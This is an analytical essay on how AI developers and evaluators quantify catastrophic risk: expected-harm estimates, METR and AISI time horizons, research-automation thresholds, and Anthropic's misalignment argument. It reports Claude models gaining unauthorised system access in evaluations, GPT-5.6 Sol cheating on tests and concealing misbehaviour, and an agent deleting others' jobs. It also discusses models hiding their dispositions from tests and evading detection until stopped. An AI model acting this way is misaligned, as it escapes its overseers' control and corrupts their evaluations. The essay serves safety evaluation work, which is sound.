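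OpenAI is preparing for its Critical level in biology by looking at separate bottlenecks. With 25 scientists and biosecurity experts, it identified five areas to monitor: creative ideas, novel design, laboratory assistance, operational assistance and laboratory automation. Estimating how improvements in these areas combine would be more useful than setting five unrelated scores.

### The objection that the numbers are guesses

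Critics can reasonably object that nobody knows how many people would attempt a biological attack or how much damage they would cause. Errors in the inputs also multiply. If each of the three inputs in the cyber example could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the combined estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of about seven. The $3.5 billion that the model adds could then be anywhere from about $0.5 billion to $23 billion. If all three inputs were off by a factor of three in the same direction, the estimate would be wrong by a factor of 27.

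But a threshold in words depends on the same guesses. Suppose a developer decides that raising a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5% is not yet "meaningful" help. If a successful attack would kill 1,000 people, the developer is accepting about 40 extra expected deaths a year if ten people try each year, and 4,000 if 1,000 people try. The decision makes sense only with some view of how many people would try, even if nobody writes it down. Google DeepMind's thresholds refer to "additional expected harm", which is what the formula calculates, but they do not give the inputs.

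Writing the guesses down lets other people correct them, which is hard to do with a word like "meaningful". For example, an insurer may know how much a typical ransomware attack costs, and a police force may know how many groups are active.

Numbers can still make a weak argument look precise, and a developer that wants to release a model can choose inputs that favour release. An average can also hide the worst outcomes. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people has the same expected harm as 1,000 certain deaths, but a government might reasonably treat the pandemic risk as worse. The December 2025 method partly deals with this by also estimating the chance that damage exceeds a given amount.

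There have been few biological attacks to learn from, so a range for the number of attempts a year reflects the uncertainty better than a single estimate. A developer can repeat the calculation with 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts. If it would add the same safeguards each time, it does not need to know the true number. If its decision changes between 10 and 100, better evidence about how many people would try is probably more useful than another benchmark.

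## When the threat is the model and not a user

An estimate of expected harm usually starts with the number of people who would try to cause it. Two threat models in the safety frameworks include no such people. In one, a model pursues a harmful aim that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging the safety research it does for its developer. In the other, AI speeds up AI research so much that new capabilities arrive before their safeguards are ready.

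OpenAI has High and Critical thresholds for the second threat, which it calls AI self-improvement. It treats abilities relevant to the first, such as working for long periods without direction, self-copying and undermining safeguards, as research categories, which have no such thresholds. Anthropic has a threshold for each threat. The one for misaligned models (models whose behaviour departs from what their developer intended) covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. The first two conditions depend on how people use the model, so capability tests can't determine whether they are met. The same model could be below the threshold when used as a chatbot and above it when used to help train its successor.

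### One try or a million

A person using a model to write an attack can generate 50 versions, discard the 49 that fail and use the one that works. When a model acts against its own developer, each failure may alert somebody, and the developer can then restrict every copy of the model at once. Pass@1 therefore fits this threat better than pass@k, and success on all k attempts fits a plan that can't tolerate any failure.

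Rare events matter again when the same model runs very many times. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. A letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, puts the number of runs Anthropic reviewed at 141,006, or about 47,000 runs per incident. At that rate, a test with 1,000 runs would have had a 2% chance of including an incident, while a million runs would produce about 21.

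This rate would not apply to ordinary use, because the models ran without their cyber safeguards and a misconfigured test environment had given them internet access. It is also imprecise because it is based on only three incidents, and the true rate could be anywhere from one in 16,000 to one in 230,000. The letter asks whether Anthropic can confirm that there were no other incidents.

If a model rarely succeeds, the danger of running it many times depends on what happens after its failures. Suppose each try has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and the developer stops all copies of the model as soon as it notices a failure. If the developer notices one failure in 100, the model has about a 1% chance of succeeding before it is stopped, however many times it runs. If the developer notices only one failure in 100,000, that chance is about 91% if the model keeps trying.

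### The time horizon and its reliability level

Evaluators often use a model's time horizon to measure how much it can do alone. METR, a research non-profit that tests models' ability to work without supervision, developed the best-known version. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is predicted to succeed at a given rate. A model with an 8-hour horizon at 50% is predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert eight hours, and it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

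METR has people attempt most of the tasks to find out how long they take, runs the model six times on each task, and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve assumes that the log-odds of success fall by a fixed amount b each time the task length doubles:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(H / t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task length and H is the 50% horizon. Suppose H is 8 hours and b is 0.7. At an 80% chance of success, the odds are 4 to 1 and their natural logarithm is 1.39. Dividing by 0.7 gives about two halvings of the task length, from 8 hours to 2. At 99%, the odds are 99 to 1 and their logarithm is 4.6, which gives 6.6 halvings, from 8 hours to about 5 minutes.

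| Success rate | Task length | Threat it suits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 760 hours | A model that runs many times and whose failures go unnoticed |
| 50% | 8 hours | Faster AI research, where people or programs can check results and repeat failed runs |
| 80% | 2 hours | A model that does important work with little review |
| 99% | 5 minutes | A harmful act that has to work the first time |

The same model therefore looks capable of a day's work or of almost nothing, depending on the threat. The figure of 760 hours at 1% is extrapolated far beyond the longest task in METR's collection, so it shows only how sensitive the measure is to the chosen level.

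In practice the curve can be flatter than in this example. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 as a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, which implies a b of about 0.4. The earlier GPT-5.2 had horizons of 5.9 hours and 66 minutes, so the 50% horizon doubled between the two models while the 80% horizon rose by only 6%. This is rapid progress if the worry is research automation, but hardly any if the worry is a model that has to avoid mistakes. The difference in growth may be partly noise, since the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5 to 61 hours.

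A 50% success rate can also be an average over tasks a model always completes and tasks it always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model that could choose its own way of doing harm might therefore stick to the kind of task it always completes.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of a fault, even a perfect model would score only 98%. Showing with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at least 99% of the time on one kind of task takes about 300 successes in a row.

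METR has used the 50% horizon for both threats. It estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. Partly on that basis, METR judged the model a low-risk improvement both for the automation of AI research and for rogue replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps running outside anyone's control. Using the 50% horizon is cautious for a plan that has to work the first time, because with a b of 0.7 the 99% horizon would be under two minutes. It is less cautious if a model could try thousands of times without anybody noticing.

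### When the hard tasks run out

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies the same method to hacking, reporting horizons at 80% reliability with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Leaving out any single model keeps the revised estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's software tasks give a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

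Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, but AISI could not determine by how much. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. Without failures, a logistic curve can't show where success starts to fall off, so a horizon of 20 hours fits the results about as well as one of 200.

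The token limit made the models fail more often, which kept the measure usable for longer. Without the limit, they succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate horizons. The limit also keeps results comparable over time, but it makes them a poor guide to what a model could do acting alone inside its developer's systems, where it might use far more tokens.

METR has the same problem. Of the 228 tasks in its current collection, 31 take 8 hours or longer (METR, 2026). Since May 2026, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and it reported Mythos Preview's horizon only as at least 16 hours. As the tasks become too easy, small choices in the analysis matter more. In a March post, METR (2026) explains that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones.

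The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June had a further difficulty, because the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) gives three results:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

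METR considers none of these a robust measurement. How to count cheating depends on the threat. If the concern is that a model could advance AI research, counting cheating as failure makes sense, because a stolen answer does nothing to advance research. But a model that gets round the rules of a test has shown an ability that would be useful for acting against its developer. If the concern is a misaligned model, the highest figure may be more relevant, even though METR can't measure it reliably.

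METR still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities. When Metavert checked METR's page in early October, the last logged update was from May, so the page had no time horizon for GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September.

### Thresholds for AI research

On 8 July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research, and it applied the new version in the August Risk Report. OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025.

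| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Help for researchers | High: like giving each one a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | No threshold |
| Replacing researchers | Critical: a superhuman research-scientist agent | A model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five |
| Speed of progress | Critical: a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Double the rate of progress, plausibly because of automation and likely to accelerate further |
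| Baseline | OpenAI's researchers and progress in 2024 | The rate Anthropic would otherwise expect, and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed significantly |

OpenAI's speed criterion confirms that progress has accelerated more than it warns that it will. If progress is five times as fast as in 2024, waiting three months to see whether the pace lasts would allow 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate. OpenAI calls the speed criterion a lagging indicator and intends the superhuman agent to serve as the leading one.

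Anthropic measures the rate of progress by "effective scaleup", which combines growth in computing power with better algorithms. In its example, the baseline is a ninefold scaleup in a year, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power.

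Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI only prevents a slowdown. Suppose progress would have dropped to threefold a year without AI tools, and AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress on a log scale, but the threshold is still not met. Anthropic argues that if the slowdown and the AI speedup keep cancelling out, there is no reason to expect runaway progress. This is reasonable as long as the cause of the slowdown persists. If the cause was a temporary shortage of chips, progress could jump to 81-fold a year when the shortage ended, even though the models had not changed and this criterion had given no earlier warning.

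Anthropic regards a doubling as a possible early warning. Its most acute scenario, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, is a scaleup of 1,000 to 10 billion times within a year. Against the ninefold baseline, a thousandfold scaleup is only about three times the normal rate, so the warning would come fairly late at the lower end of that range.

### Measuring the speed-up

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that finding out requires evidence from inside AI companies. Some of Anthropic's internal figures have reached the public through gentic.news, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

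| Measure | Recent figure at Anthropic | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 62.8% on CoBench, a test of diagnosing past research problems | Choosing problems, and solving ones that nobody has solved |
| Staff survey | A median estimate of about four times the output with Mythos Preview, from 130 research staff in March | What staff would have done without the model, and how much the extra output was worth |
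| Share of the work | Claude writes 80% of the code | Who decided what to build, and who checked it |
| Overall progress | Research is significantly faster because of AI, but not twice as fast | How much of the change AI caused |

CoBench uses problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that scores 85% might be able to replace its research staff. The test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, so Model 2 could probably diagnose more than 62.8% of all such problems. This filter also lowered Mythos Preview's score, which was 54.8%, and makes the improvement between the two models look larger than it was.

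The survey and the estimate of overall progress could both be right, though they seem to conflict. Suppose AI makes 60% of the work in a project four times as fast and doesn't affect the other 40%. The project then takes 55% as long, so it is about 1.8 times as fast overall. The Next Web reports that human review of code has become this kind of bottleneck at Anthropic. Staff may also overestimate their gains, because they have to guess how much they would have done without AI.

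The share of code a model writes is also weaker evidence than the share of research it leads, because a model can write every line for an experiment someone else designed. Comparing model and human choices of what to do next in a research session gives some evidence of how well models can lead. Gentic.news reports that the best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Staff still had the advantage in deciding which problems matter and when to abandon an approach.

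For this threat, the speed of progress comes closest to the quantity that matters, which is how much AI speeds up capability research relative to safety work. Suppose a dangerous capability and the safeguards for it are both a year away. If AI doubles the speed of capability research and makes safety work 1.5 times as fast, the capability arrives after six months and the safeguards after eight. If AI doubles the speed of both, they arrive together. None of the four measures separates the two kinds of work, and some safety work is hard to speed up. For example, a time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, partly because people have to review suspicious runs.

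Anthropic rates the overall risk from automated research as low, with less confidence than before.

### From capability and disposition to risk

The August Risk Report also sets out a formal argument about misaligned models. It considers eight ways in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe, including sabotaging safety research and operating outside the company's control. Anthropic distinguishes misalignment it already knows about from severe forms it may have missed, and divides the latter into those that affect a model's behaviour broadly and those that appear only in certain situations. For each kind, the risk is a product of three terms:

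risk = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm nobody prevents

The first term concerns the model's disposition, or what it tends to do, and capability enters mainly through the other two. But the argument depends most on one claim about capability, that current models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. If they are not good at it, the absence of severe misbehaviour in tests and everyday use is good evidence about their disposition, but otherwise it is much weaker evidence.

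Some invented numbers illustrate how much depends on this claim. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and that tests would reveal it 90% of the time. If they reveal nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. If the model could hide its disposition so that tests would reveal it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 8%. Such a model could also do more harm and would be harder to stop. If the expected harm rises from 10% to 50% of a full catastrophe, and the share of harm that is not prevented rises from 20% to 80%, the total risk is about 150 times as high as in the first case. The three terms are therefore not independent safeguards, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

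Recent evidence on the claim is mixed. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how hard a problem OpenAI's Astra can solve without writing down its reasoning, and estimates that its 50% horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same team had earlier predicted that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028. The result suggests that one ability relevant to covert action is growing faster than expected, although solving problems silently is not the same as deceiving anybody.

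Observed misbehaviour is also hard to interpret. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured by how openly it did so, because more serious tendencies would probably have been noticed too. METR would worry more if future models showed far less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A falling rate of observed misbehaviour can therefore mean that models have become safer or better at hiding it.

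Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low", although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz agrees that the risk is at least low and leans towards medium. He doubts that the eight pathways cover enough, because preparing for them does little to show that a developer is ready for a danger not on the list.

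Mowshowitz also objects that the argument covers deliberate harm but not honest mistakes. The Risk Report describes an agent at Anthropic that deleted other computing jobs, apparently by accident. The relevant metric for such accidents is the error rate per run multiplied by the number of runs, and skill at acting covertly hardly matters. A model with a higher reliability score would cause fewer accidents, but it would also be more likely to succeed at a deliberate plan to cause harm.
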